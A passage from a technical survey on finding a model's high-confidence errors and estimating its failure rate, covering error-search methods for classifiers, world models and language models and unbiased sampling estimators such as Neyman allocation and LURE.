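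On the pictures, the algorithm often returned to a partition of white chihuahuas and one of brown dogs, but checked white cats, which were in the training data, less often. The descriptions help a developer see what kind of input is failing. However, the experimenters created most of these failures by removing whole subgroups, so the errors were likely to cluster. The results show that the method can exploit clusters, but not how often an ordinary model's confident errors form them.

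### Many errors or many kinds of error

*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) argues against giving every confident error the same reward. Under that scheme, a near-duplicate of a known error counts as much as an error from a new failure region, and an outlier counts as much as an error from a dense part of the input space. The scheme also gives no reward for finding out how far a failure region extends. In the paper's cat-and-dog experiment, the first five errors that a bandit search found included several similar images of tabby cats near a cage.

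They score a search by how much of the test set its errors cover:

U = Σₓ cₓ · max sim(x, q),

where the sum covers every input x in the test set, cₓ is the model's confidence on x, and the maximum is over the errors q found so far. The similarity sim falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows.

In a hypothetical example, a test set has two groups of 100 inputs each, and the model has 0.9 confidence on every input. Similarity is 1 between inputs in the same group and 0 between inputs in different groups. Finding five errors in one group scores 90, while finding one error in each group scores 180, even though a simple count of errors would rank the five higher.

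The search method for this objective multiplies each input's estimated chance of being an error by the coverage it would add, and checks the input with the highest product. After each check, it updates the estimated chance of error for similar inputs. Bansal and Weld report that it scored between 24% and 46% higher than the bandit method on four datasets modelled on those of Lakkaraju and colleagues. On average, it reached 61% of the score of a search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance. The bandit method scored below a search that took the least confident predictions first. Bansal and Weld expected this because the bandit method was designed to maximise a different reward.

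Bansal and Weld also report that their search beat the least-confident-first search on every dataset. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found that least-confident-first achieved the higher coverage score on all four datasets, which they took from Bansal and Weld's published files. They ran each search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs, with 100 checks per run. They attribute the result to the coverage score, which credits an error for being near confident predictions even if the model was not especially confident on the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting many of the easier, less confident errors.

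### More errors than the confidence implies

Maurer and Bennette have a broader objection to searches that count errors above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, a calibrated model is wrong on 35% of the inputs just above it. A search that finds errors there at that rate only confirms what the model's confidence already implied. They propose the standardised discovery ratio,

SDR = errors found / Σ(1 − c),

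where the sum covers every checked input and c is the model's confidence on it. If a tester checks 50 predictions with 90% confidence, the expected number of errors is five. Finding five gives an SDR of 1, and finding ten gives an SDR of 2.

Their own search gives an error at confidence c a reward of log(1/(1 − c)), so an error at 99% confidence counts twice as much as one at 90%. It also adds a penalty for leaving parts of the test set far from any known error. On the cat-and-dog pictures, its median SDR was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and least-confident-first searches. On the two datasets of film-related sentences, where the model was most overconfident just above the threshold, all four methods had similar SDRs.

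#### Adversarial distance

An image's distance from the decision boundary can also help to rank confident predictions. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, measure how much an image has to change before the classifier changes its answer, and compare this with other images of similar confidence:

1. Alter the image, for example with random noise, until the classifier gives a different answer. Then reduce the alteration in small steps while keeping the different answer.
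2. Average the remaining change over all the pixels.
3. Do this for every image and fit a curve that predicts the average change from the classifier's confidence.
4. Subtract the predicted change from the actual one. The result is the adversarial distance.

The tester first checks the images with the lowest adversarial distance. These images are closer to the decision boundary than their confidence suggests, perhaps because the classifier relied on a fragile cue such as a light background. The ranking requires no labels, but the classifier has to process many altered copies of each image.

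Bennette and colleagues tested it on three image classifiers. They had trained one on pictures of cats and dogs that included no black cats, tested another on grey versions of the colour photographs it had learned from, and deliberately overfitted the third to pictures of footwear. They used temperature scaling on all three to reduce ordinary miscalibration. Each search checked 50 predictions with confidence above 65%, and they repeated the search on 1,000 random subsets.

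On cats and dogs, the first 20 checks by adversarial distance found four times as many errors as the model's confidence implied, while the other searches found about the expected number. This classifier showed little overconfidence overall, so the search had found predictions that were less reliable than others with the same confidence. Many of the errors were on light-coloured dogs or dogs on light backgrounds, which matches the bias in the training data. After 50 checks, the ratio fell to a little over two, so the ranking was most useful near the top.

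Checking the least confident predictions first still found more errors in total. It also found more than the bandit method, contrary to the result of Lakkaraju and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and the bandit method does relatively better when a model's confidence is badly wrong in a few identifiable groups. On a reasonably calibrated model, errors are easiest to find among the predictions just above the threshold.

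### Asking people to contradict a rule

The algorithms described so far can only find errors already in the collection. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines an algorithmic search with people's ability to invent new cases. The method first fits short rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker then receives a review that fits the rule. If it is negative, the worker has found a confident error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, for instance by writing that the best part was the end credits. A worker who can't do this may reject the task.

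In tests on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, this method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than the bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. The score was one point per confident error minus the cost of the worker's action. Choosing the rules with a bandit algorithm made little difference compared with choosing them randomly. The rules helped greatly on two datasets but not on film reviews, where the model confidently predicted the positive class for only about 61% of the inputs that fit a rule.

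Much of the gain came from reviews that workers had rewritten, which the bandit method could not produce. A rewritten review can prove that the model relies too heavily on a word, but it may be one that nobody would normally write. The number of such errors is therefore an even poorer guide to how the model performs in ordinary use than the number of real web pages found in Beat the Machine.

Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, point out that people cannot rewrite a photograph as easily as a sentence, and that searching only selected partitions can miss errors scattered thinly elsewhere. Their method compares two lists for each confidently classified image: the images most similar to it in the model's internal representation, and those most similar in captions written by people. If the lists differ greatly, the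 prediction is likely to be wrong. In one example, a model trained only on zebras, birds and trains called an aeroplane a bird with 99.9% confidence. The experiment used existing captions, five per image. Without them, labelling every image would probably take a tester less work than writing captions.

### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Beat the Machine comparison on language models, with some people hunting for confident errors and others checking a sample chosen by the model's confidence. The closest study is *GRACE* (2025), in which people write questions that reveal their clues one at a time. The writers see which sentences make a question harder for models, and they revise the question while keeping it answerable by people. *GRACE* tests calibration on deliberately difficult questions, but does not compare the writers' success with that of an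 uncertainty-based search.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes three ways to choose which of a language model's text labels people should check: at random, by lowest confidence, or with a second model that predicts errors. People do not use their own ideas to search for errors in any of the three.

A language model might do some of the workers' job. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, gave people or GPT-3.5 Turbo examples of confident errors by two smaller models, and asked them to describe the likely cause and write new examples of it. Retraining the smaller models on the new examples reduced confident errors by 16% when people wrote them and by 22% when GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The experiment did not test whether people or GPT-3.5 Turbo were better at finding such errors.

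Audits with a fixed set of labelled questions confirm that confident errors exist. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked gpt-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions and required an answer to each. The model got 36% of them wrong, and more than half of those errors (21% of all questions) had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Okutomi selected the questions, so these percentages do not measure the model's error rate in ordinary use.

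The same study partly tests whether confident errors in language models are unusually fragile, as adversarial distance assumes for images. Okutomi made small random changes to the numerical representation of each question and measured how far a model's internal state moved. The state moved about as much on confident errors as on confident correct answers. But the errors came from gpt-4.1-mini and the measurements from three other models, so fragility might still be a useful signal when both come from the same model.

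Some confident errors occur because the model lacks information that a person has. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers depend on what a word means in a particular setting. When DeepSeek V4 Flash was not given the definition, three measures each distinguished its errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.62: disagreement between repeated answers, the entropy of those answers, and stated confidence. For common words with a new meaning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. A person who knows the local meaning could spot such errors without any uncertainty score. In another system, Jev, confidence distinguished errors only modestly well without the definition (AUROC 0.64 to 0.66), but flagged them well once the system had it.

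## Automated failure searches in simulators and prompt collections

A program can search for failures in place of human auditors, using a surrogate model to choose each test. Such a search almost always returns something that looks like a failure, so researchers need a way to check the results. They can plant failures and count how many the search recovers, compare the search with a random search of the same inputs, or retest the apparent failures under new conditions.

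### Planted failures

Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, planted failures by removing examples from classifiers' training data. Each classifier identifies the digit and colour in an image of a coloured handwritten digit. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 combinations. They trained one classifier without any 7s, another without anything in cyan, and a third without ten randomly chosen pairs of digit and colour, so each had ten gaps in known places. A random search that never repeats a combination would find one gap per ten tests on average and need about 92 tests to find all ten.

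A language model runs the AutoODD search. It picks a digit and a colour, receives the result, and reasons about what to try next, while a surrogate made of Gaussian processes records the results. In the main version, the surrogate overrides the language model's choice in about one step in ten. Martin and colleagues compared this version with one that has no override and one that overrides with a random choice.

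The search worked much better on the missing digit and the missing colour than on the scattered pairs. Once a few cyan digits have failed, the other cyan digits are obvious candidates, but finding one scattered pair doesn't help locate the next. The surrogate probably adds to the difficulty because it has a separate Gaussian process for each category. It can therefore represent a tendency for 7s to fail, but not a failure that affects only green 7s.

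Without the override, the search finished much sooner, but nothing ensured that it covered all the combinations, so it could miss failures unrelated to those it had already found. With only 100 combinations, overriding with the surrogate's choice worked about as well as overriding with a random one.

The surrogate helped more in a larger test on a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. The search could combine times of day, cloud cover, backgrounds, seasons and weather in 1,440 ways. With the surrogate's override, it found failures faster than with a random override, and found many more than with no override. Nobody had planted these failures, so the share that the search missed is unknown. An image generator produced the backgrounds, so some failures may be reactions to artificial images.

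Letting the language model query the surrogate's uncertainty directly worked worse than either kind of override, even though the model queried it more often than the override would have been triggered. Martin and colleagues attribute the worse result to the model choosing combinations inconsistently and querying the same one repeatedly.

These experiments are weak evidence about uncertainty in particular. The results appear as curves, without counts of recovered gaps. The description of the override is also inconsistent. The algorithm selects the combination with the highest predicted chance of failure, weighted by how likely that combination is in operation, but the discussion of results describes selecting the most uncertain combination. These two rules can select very different tests.

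A gap in the training data also does not always cause a failure. A classifier trained without any 7s will almost certainly misclassify every 7, but one trained on many 4s and many green digits may still classify a green 4 correctly, even if the training data had no green 4s. Anyone who plants failures this way should first confirm that the classifier fails on examples from each gap.

### A surrogate trained on other models' results

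AutoODD's surrogate starts with no information about which inputs are hard, whereas ProEval, which Huang and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, starts with the results of other models. Unlike the version of ProEval described earlier, the version used in the failure-search experiments can also make predictions for new questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The "raw" variant compares these lists directly, while the "tuned" variant first passes them through a small network trained on other models' scores.

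The target model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two sets of questions came from the benchmarks StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The search had 100 tests per run. It chose each question with the restricted-variance rule described earlier, which picks the least certain of the probable failures.

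| Search of the fixed pool | Failures, StrategyQA | Failures, GSM8K | Diversity, StrategyQA | Diversity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, raw | 48.0% | 30.0% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Surrogate, tuned | 46.0% | 28.0% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Random | 17.3% | 7.0% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In 100 checks, a tester would therefore find about 47 failures on StrategyQA instead of 17, and about 29 on GSM8K instead of 7. The first failure came after three or four questions with the surrogate, compared with nine to twelve with random selection.

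The questions the surrogate found were less varied than the random ones. The diversity score is higher when questions are spread evenly over topics and when their embeddings differ. The surrogate's questions covered topics about as evenly as the random ones, but their embeddings were more alike. This naturally results from predicting failures by similarity to known failures, and the preference for high variance only partly counteracts it.

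The comparison shows that the surrogate as a whole is useful, but not how much its uncertainty contributes. A simpler search that ignores variance and checks the questions other models fail most often would probably also beat random choice by a wide margin, but the experiment did not include one.

### Writing new test questions

A pool search cannot find failures outside the pool, so Huang and colleagues also used the surrogate to guide a second language model, Gemini 3 Pro, in writing new questions. They showed Gemini the highest-scoring questions from the pool, told it that these questions probably make the target fail, and asked it to work out what the questions have in common and write a harder one.

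The new questions tend to be on the same subject as the examples, such as counting apples. A second method therefore also assigns a topic and asks the writer to apply the examples' pattern to that topic. The method chooses topics with a bandit rule that treats each failure as a reward.

| How the writer was guided | Failures, StrategyQA | Failures, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's examples, raw | 40.3% | 27.7% |
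| Surrogate's examples, tuned | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Surrogate's examples and a topic, raw | 26.0% | 31.3% |
| Surrogate's examples and a topic, tuned | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Random topic, no examples | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| No guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |

On mathematics, every variant that used the surrogate found at least 20.7% failures, while the others found at most 7.3%. The surrogate's advantage is much less clear on StrategyQA, where unguided writing reached 30.3%, above one of the four surrogate variants and less than three points below two others.

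The 30.3% figure may overstate how well unguided writing works, for two reasons. First, the unguided questions had the least varied embeddings of any method in the StrategyQA experiment, so the writer may have repeated a few productive ideas. Second, unguided writing found failures at lower rates, between 5.1% and 20.5%, when Huang and colleagues tried nine other combinations of target model and question writer on StrategyQA-style questions. Every surrogate-guided variant they tested in those combinations did better than unguided writing.

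The surrogate's examples led to more recorded failures than random examples without an assigned topic. This is the fairest comparison because the writer received the same instructions in both cases. On StrategyQA, the failure rates were 40.3% and 33.0% with the surrogate's examples, compared with 22.3% with random examples. On GSM8K, the rates were 27.7% and 20.7%, compared with 6.3%.

#### Checking the recorded failures

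The question writer also supplies the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, the search may record a failure when the target is right, or miss one when both models make the same mistake. To measure this problem, four of the researchers independently solved 80 randomly chosen questions. Gemini 3 Pro's answer was correct for 72 of them. On the other eight, the target's answers were as follows:

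- On five, the target gave the same wrong answer, so the search missed a failure.
- On two, it gave a different wrong answer, so the search was right to record a failure.
- On one, it gave the correct answer with flawed reasoning, and the search recorded a failure.

Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds, because the wrong reference answers hid more failures than they created. The 80 questions support this conclusion, but they cover several methods and two subjects, so they include few recorded failures from any one method.

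The check also does not establish whether the questions make sense. In one failure printed in the paper, a contestant answers 15 questions and has three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 11.25 correct answers. Another asks how many jelly beans go into each bowl when someone divides 85 equally between two. A search that rewards failures may increasingly turn up faulty questions like these, because the target can fail them no matter how capable it is.

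Using the same writer for every method does not remove this risk, since only some of the prompts ask for a harder question. A pool search has a similar problem, because a benchmark question with a wrong reference answer looks like one that most good models fail. In both cases, a person needs to read the recorded failures before developers act on them.

#### Unlike source models

Huang and colleagues measured the harm from dissimilar source models on a related task, estimating a model's average error rate. Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model, fails differently from most of the others. The surrogate's estimate of Gemma's error rate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 percentage points, while a random sample of the same size was off by 6.3 points on average. In another test with only two source models at a time, the worst pairs produced errors up to 100 times as large as the best pairs did.

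The proposed safeguard groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only source models from the target's group. If that group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. This limits its use on models with a new design or unusual training, which testers may have the most reason to examine.

#### Estimates of average performance

ProEval estimates a model's overall error rate by averaging the surrogate's predictions over the whole benchmark. With labels for about 16 StrategyQA questions, its estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for a random sample. When the surrogate received labels for randomly chosen questions, its estimate was off by 1.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other models' results rather than from the choice of questions.

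### Searching the settings of a simulator

World models predict how a scene will change after a sequence of actions. A robot can use these predictions to compare plans before it moves, so a large error may lead it to choose a bad plan. BasinLens, a search method by Shi and colleagues, looks for valid starting positions from which the predictions go badly wrong.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent has to push a block to a goal. Each input has six numbers, which give the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, the block and the goal. Each number can take five values, which makes 15,625 combinations, and 12,016 remain after excluding those in which the block starts too close to the agent or the goal. For each input the search tests, the simulation runs eight times with different random seeds. The input's score is the average of the four largest prediction errors, and a score of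 at least 1.60 counts as a failure.

BasinLens fits a Gaussian process to the scores. Its candidates are the inputs with the highest upper confidence bounds, which can be anywhere in the space, and inputs that differ in a single coordinate from one of the four worst cases so far. It ranks all the candidates together, with a bonus for being close to bad cases and another for being far from inputs it has already tested. Shi and colleagues compared it with random search and with a search that uses only the upper confidence bound. The table gives the share of 64 runs that found at least one failure.

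| Tests per run | Random | Upper confidence bound | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

Both surrogate searches clearly beat random search. The success rate of random search suggests that only about 20 of the 12,016 inputs exceed the threshold, so an efficient search can do much better than a random one.

The evidence that BasinLens improves on the plain upper confidence bound is weaker. With 64 tests, only BasinLens found a failure in 18 of the paired runs, and only the plain search found one in nine. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 6% of the time (p = 0.061). With 16 or 32 tests, the plain search was slightly ahead. BasinLens had a more consistent but small advantage in the worst score found with 64 tests, which averaged 1.572 against 1.547 for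 the plain search (p = 0.0027).

Even with 64 tests, 45% of the BasinLens runs found no failure, although the library contained some. A tester who runs the search once and finds nothing should not conclude that the model is safe.

The surrogate was less useful where bad cases were common. In a library of 431 inputs, the aim was to find any of the worst 5%. After eight tests, the plain upper confidence bound had succeeded in 47.5% of runs and random search in 36.1%. After 32 tests, random search had succeeded in 82.8%, standard BasinLens in 80.3% and the plain upper confidence bound in 80.1%. Two variants designed for this kind of library, one of which models how pairs of coordinates interact, reached about 96%. In four experiments on Atari games, where the search varied the opening actions, either random search or an upper confidence bound did best.

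### Repeatable regions and lucky extremes

A search reports the highest of many noisy scores, and the highest score is usually partly luck. Suppose 64 inputs all have a true risk of 1.0, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the 64 measurements will be about 1.47 on average, but new measurements of that input will average 1.0. The search would appear to have found a failure even though every input was equally risky.

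Shi and colleagues checked for this by testing some of the inputs BasinLens had selected on random seeds that the search had not used. These inputs came from a smaller library of 576, from which BasinLens had selected 27 different inputs over 128 runs. The 24 with full results had an average risk of 1.311 on the new seeds, still slightly higher than the 1.186 for the simulator's default starting position on the same seeds.

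This check does not show that BasinLens finds worse failures than other methods. The inputs selected by random search had an average risk of 1.292 on the new seeds, and those selected by the plain upper confidence bound averaged 1.278. In a library this small, 32 random tests are often enough to find an input that is almost as bad.

The experiment with 12,016 inputs did not include a check on new seeds, so some of the failures behind the 54.7% may be due to chance. The comparison between methods is still fair because every method used the same stored scores, but the number of repeatable failures is uncertain.

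#### Neighbouring inputs

A failure can repeat on new seeds and still occur at only one exact starting position. To test whether failures extended over a region, Shi and colleagues took the eight worst inputs that BasinLens had found in a library of 3,510. They moved one coordinate at a time to the next grid value, a shift of roughly 100 pixels, and measured each neighbour's risk on new seeds. They did the same for eight inputs with middling scores and eight random ones.

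| Average risk in the neighbourhood of | First set of seeds | Second set of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| The worst inputs found | 0.997 | 1.252 |
| Inputs with middling scores | 0.653 | 0.608 |
| Random inputs | 0.648 | 0.546 |

The neighbours of the worst inputs were clearly riskier than the others with both sets of seeds, although the gap was about half as large with the first set. This is good evidence that the search had found a failure region, because if the worst inputs had been extreme only by chance, their neighbours would have looked much like the others. It does not show how many regions there are, since the eight neighbourhoods can overlap and several of the worst inputs may belong to the same region.

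#### What the score measures

In these experiments, a separate tool reads positions from the world model's internal state, and errors in that tool could look like failures of the world model. Shi and colleagues examined this in another task, in which an agent moves between two rooms. Changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted future position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The tool's own error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so it cannot explain most of the increase. In the bad case, the predicted agent stopped moving after the first few steps while the real one continued.

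High prediction error also did not clearly make planning worse. In the block-pushing task, one planner ranked possible actions by the world model's predictions, and another ranked them by their actual outcomes in the simulator. The progress lost by relying on the world model, measured as the gap between the two planners, was 0.443 for high-risk inputs, 0.471 for inputs with middling scores and 0.328 for random ones. Each group had only four inputs, so these differences may be due to chance. Still, a tester looking for bad plans may need to search for them directly instead of assuming that they occur where prediction error is highest.

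### Grouping failures into recurring modes

Questions in ordinary language have no grid like the one for starting positions, so it is harder to define which questions are neighbours. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead group a language model's failures after finding them, and call a group with a shared type of error a failure mode.

ProbeLLM searches with a tree instead of a Gaussian process, and each new question in the tree develops from an earlier one. It uses a bandit rule to choose which question to develop next, based on the failure rate among the questions already derived from each one. The only uncertainty in this search comes from how rarely it has developed a question. One part of the tree explores new topics, and the other makes small changes to existing questions. The language model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to work out the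 correct answers.

The grouping has four steps:

1. A language model describes what is wrong with each incorrect answer. An embedding model then turns the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that failures are close together if they involve similar errors as well as similar topics.
2. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups of failures and leaves isolated ones ungrouped.
3. For each group, the method selects some typical failures and some near the edge. It pairs each failure near the edge with the most similar question that the target answered correctly.
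4. A language model uses these examples to write a short description of the failure mode.

Correct answers help to show where a failure mode stops. For example, suppose a model miscounts the days between two dates only when the period includes 29 February. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that the model cannot do arithmetic with dates. Correct answers to similar questions without a leap day would make that description more precise.

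#### How many modes there are

For four target models, the failures ProbeLLM found formed between 10 and 19 groups, while failures on existing benchmarks formed between two and six. ProbeLLM's groups were also much smaller, so part of the increase may come from dividing failures more finely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and grouped them again. Few of the groups contained failures from both, which suggests that ProbeLLM found new kinds of error. But a language model wrote ProbeLLM's questions, and differences in style from the benchmark questions could also explain why the failures were grouped separately.

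The number of failure modes is a poor measure of how varied a model's failures are. Across 12 target models, it had a correlation of 0.864 with the error rate. Every model received the same number of test questions, so a model that failed more often had more failures to group. If the number of modes drops from one version of a model to the next, that may therefore mean only that the new version makes fewer errors.

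For the five models with reported figures, between 32% and 51% of failures did not fit into any group. These failures may be one-off mistakes, or they may belong to modes that the search had barely sampled. The groups also depend on the settings of the clustering algorithm. Pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one setting were together under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model.

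#### Checking questions and descriptions

In a human review, about 94% of ProbeLLM's questions were answerable, 96% were unambiguous, and 94% had a correct reference answer. These are good results for automatically written tests, but the remaining errors can make up a larger share of the failures than of all the questions. If a model fails 40% of the questions and 6.4% of all questions have wrong reference answers, those wrong answers could account for up to about one in six of its recorded failures. Small groups of failures are especially vulnerable, since a few faulty questions of the same type could look like a failure mode that does not exist.

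A tester can check a failure mode much as Shi and colleagues checked a region of starting positions. The tester writes new questions that fit the description of the failure mode and similar ones that fall just outside it, then compares the failure rates. If the model fails much more often on the questions that fit, the description can predict new failures. If the rates are similar, the description may only summarise the failures the search found.

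## Sampled tests that estimate how often a model fails

A developer deciding whether to release a model, or whether a new version improves on the old one, needs the failure rate over all the questions. A search that finds many failures does not measure this rate. For example, the 48% failure rate among the StrategyQA questions that ProEval selected reflects how well its surrogate predicted failures.

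In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 inputs, a model is uncertain about 200 and gets 40% of these wrong, which is 80 errors. It is confident about the other 800 and gets 2% wrong, which is 16 errors. The true error rate is therefore 96 in 1,000, or 9.6%. The tester knows which inputs the model is uncertain about, but can label only 100 of the 1,000.

### Selection bias in tests of uncertain inputs

To find as many errors as possible, the tester should label only uncertain inputs, which would yield about 40 errors. Reading this as a 40% error rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of four. Labelling all 200 uncertain inputs would not correct the mistake, because the tester would still estimate 40% and would not have seen any of the 16 confident errors.

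The bias can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model is uncertain about only 50 inputs and gets 60% of them wrong, but only 2% of the other 950. It makes 49 errors, about half as many as the first model. A test of only the uncertain inputs would still make it look worse, with an error rate of 60% against the first model's 40%. *Active Testing* warns that the bias is stronger for overconfident models, so it does not cancel out when a tester compares models.

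### Weighting by group size

The tester can avoid the bias by sampling both groups and weighting each group's error rate by its size. Suppose 47 uncertain inputs contain 19 errors and 53 confident inputs contain one. The raw error rate in this sample is 20%, but the weighted estimate is

0.2 × 19/47 + 0.8 × 1/53 = 9.6%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the pool's true error rate, but the estimate from a single sample can still differ from that rate. About a third of the time, the 53 confident inputs contain no errors, and the estimate is then around 8%. The estimate also applies only to this pool, so it describes the model in use only if the pool resembles the inputs the model will receive.

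The split between 47 and 53 comes from Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For independent draws, the variance of the weighted estimate is

Σₕ Wₕ²σₕ²/mₕ,

where Wₕ is group h's share of the pool, σₕ is the standard deviation of the loss within the group, and mₕ is the number of labels spent there. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when mₕ is proportional to Wₕσₕ. If a group has an error rate of p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 for the uncertain group and 0.14 for the confident one. Multiplying by the group shares gives 0.098 and 0.112, hence 47 and 53 labels.

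| How the tester spends 100 labels | Errors found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 47 uncertain, 53 confident | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 20 uncertain, 80 confident | 10 | 2.5 points |
| At random from the whole pool | 10 | 2.9 points |
| 90 uncertain, 10 confident | 36 | 3.7 points |

Neyman allocation has about half the variance of uniform sampling, which would need nearly 200 labels to be as precise. The 90–10 split in the last row concentrates too heavily on uncertain inputs. It finds far more errors, but its estimate is less precise than one from uniform sampling, because only ten labels come from the other 80% of the pool.

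The tester doesn't know σₕ in advance and has to guess it. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### Importance weighting

Instead of dividing the pool into groups, a tester can give each input its own probability of selection. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on input i, N the number of inputs in the pool, and R the average loss over the pool, which the tester wants to know. If the tester draws input i with probability q(i) and records ℓᵢ/(N q(i)), the expected value of the record is

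Σᵢ q(i) × ℓᵢ/(N q(i)) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ = R.

The selection probability cancels, so an input that is twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much when it does.

The ideal q(i) is proportional to the loss, q(i) = ℓᵢ/(NR). Every recorded value then equals R, so a single label gives the right answer. Choosing q(i) this way requires knowing all the losses in advance, but it shows that inputs with large losses should be sampled often, so that a large loss never also has a large weight.

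*Active Testing* substitutes the expected loss for the unknown one:

a(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y),

where f(x) is the target model's output, π(y|x) is a surrogate's probability that y is the correct label, and the sum covers all possible labels. If the loss only counts wrong answers, a(x) is the surrogate's probability that the target is wrong. If it is the log loss, a(x) is the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, which is high when the target gives little probability to a label that the surrogate considers likely.

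Expected loss includes aleatoric uncertainty. An input whose label is a coin flip, such as A in the first section's example, contributes half an error on average even though its mutual information is zero. In an experiment on clothing images, *Active Testing* found that choosing inputs by mutual information gave worse estimates than choosing them by predictive entropy.

However, expected loss is not quite the right substitute. As Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, point out, the variance depends on the squares of the losses. For M independent draws, it is

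(1/M) × [(1/N²) Σᵢ ℓᵢ²/q(i) − R²].

When the losses are unknown, the best q(i) is proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss. This is the same as making q(i) proportional to the expected loss if the surrogate's predictions of the losses have no uncertainty, but otherwise the two rules can differ greatly. For right-or-wrong grading with chance of error p, q(i) is proportional to √p under the squared-loss rule and to p under the expected-loss rule.

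In the 1,000-input pool, sampling in proportion to p makes each uncertain input 20 times as likely to be chosen as a confident one, but the variance is 0.0868/M, the same as uniform sampling gives. The two methods always have the same variance, R(1 − R)/M, when draws are independent, grading is right-or-wrong and p is the true chance of error. Sampling in proportion to p reduces the noise from uncertain inputs but adds an equal amount from errors on confident inputs, which are rarely drawn and heavily weighted. Sampling in proportion to √p lowers the ratio to about 4.5 and the variance to 0.0482/M.

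### The LURE estimator

Simple importance weighting fails when testers label each input only once, as they normally do. After the first label, they can draw only from the unlabelled inputs, so the weighted loss estimates only the part of R that those inputs contribute. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) corrects this in two steps.

Suppose the tester labels M inputs one at a time. At each step m, from 1 to M, the tester chooses an input iₘ from those still unlabelled, with probability q(iₘ). The loss on that input is ℓ(iₘ).

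The first step adds back the losses that the tester already knows:

aₘ = ℓ(iₘ)/(N q(iₘ)) + (1/N) Σₜ ℓ(iₜ),

where the sum covers the earlier steps t = 1 to m − 1. The first term estimates the contribution of the unlabelled inputs to R, and the second is the exact contribution of the labelled ones. Each aₘ therefore has an expected value of R, and so does their average. But this average counts early labels more than later ones, because an early loss reappears in every later term. If a tester draws 100 of 1,000 inputs uniformly, the first loss has a weight of 1.099 and the last a weight of 0.901, although nothing distinguishes them except their order.

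The second step removes this imbalance by giving more weight to the later terms. It multiplies each aₘ by

cₘ = N(N − M)/((N − m)(N − m + 1))

before averaging. Collecting everything that multiplies each loss gives the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

R̂ = (1/M) Σₘ vₘ ℓ(iₘ), with

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q(iₘ)) − 1].

Here R̂ is the estimate of R, and vₘ is the weight of the m-th label. There are N − m + 1 unlabelled inputs at step m, so (N − m + 1) q(iₘ) is the ratio of the input's probability to its probability under a uniform draw. Under uniform sampling this ratio is 1, every weight is 1, and LURE is an ordinary average. For the first of 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, an input with twice the uniform probability has a weight of 0.55, and one with a tenth of the uniform probability has a weight of 9.1. When the tester labels the whole pool, all the weights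 are 1 and the estimate is exact.

LURE is unbiased only if every unlabelled input has some chance of being selected. If the tester never samples the 800 confident inputs, LURE's average estimate is 8.0% instead of 9.6%, because it omits the 16 confident errors. Working down a list from most to least uncertain also breaks this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing an input uniformly at random a fixed fraction of the time and following the list otherwise.

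How much LURE improves precision depends on the surrogate. *Active Testing* first tested the target model's own entropy as the score, without a separate surrogate, and this did worse than uniform sampling for a standard image network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. With an ensemble of networks as the surrogate and a full training set, LURE needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on two simpler image datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The ensemble helped because it detected many confident errors whose expected loss was very low according to the target's own entropy.

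### Letting the surrogate fill in missing labels

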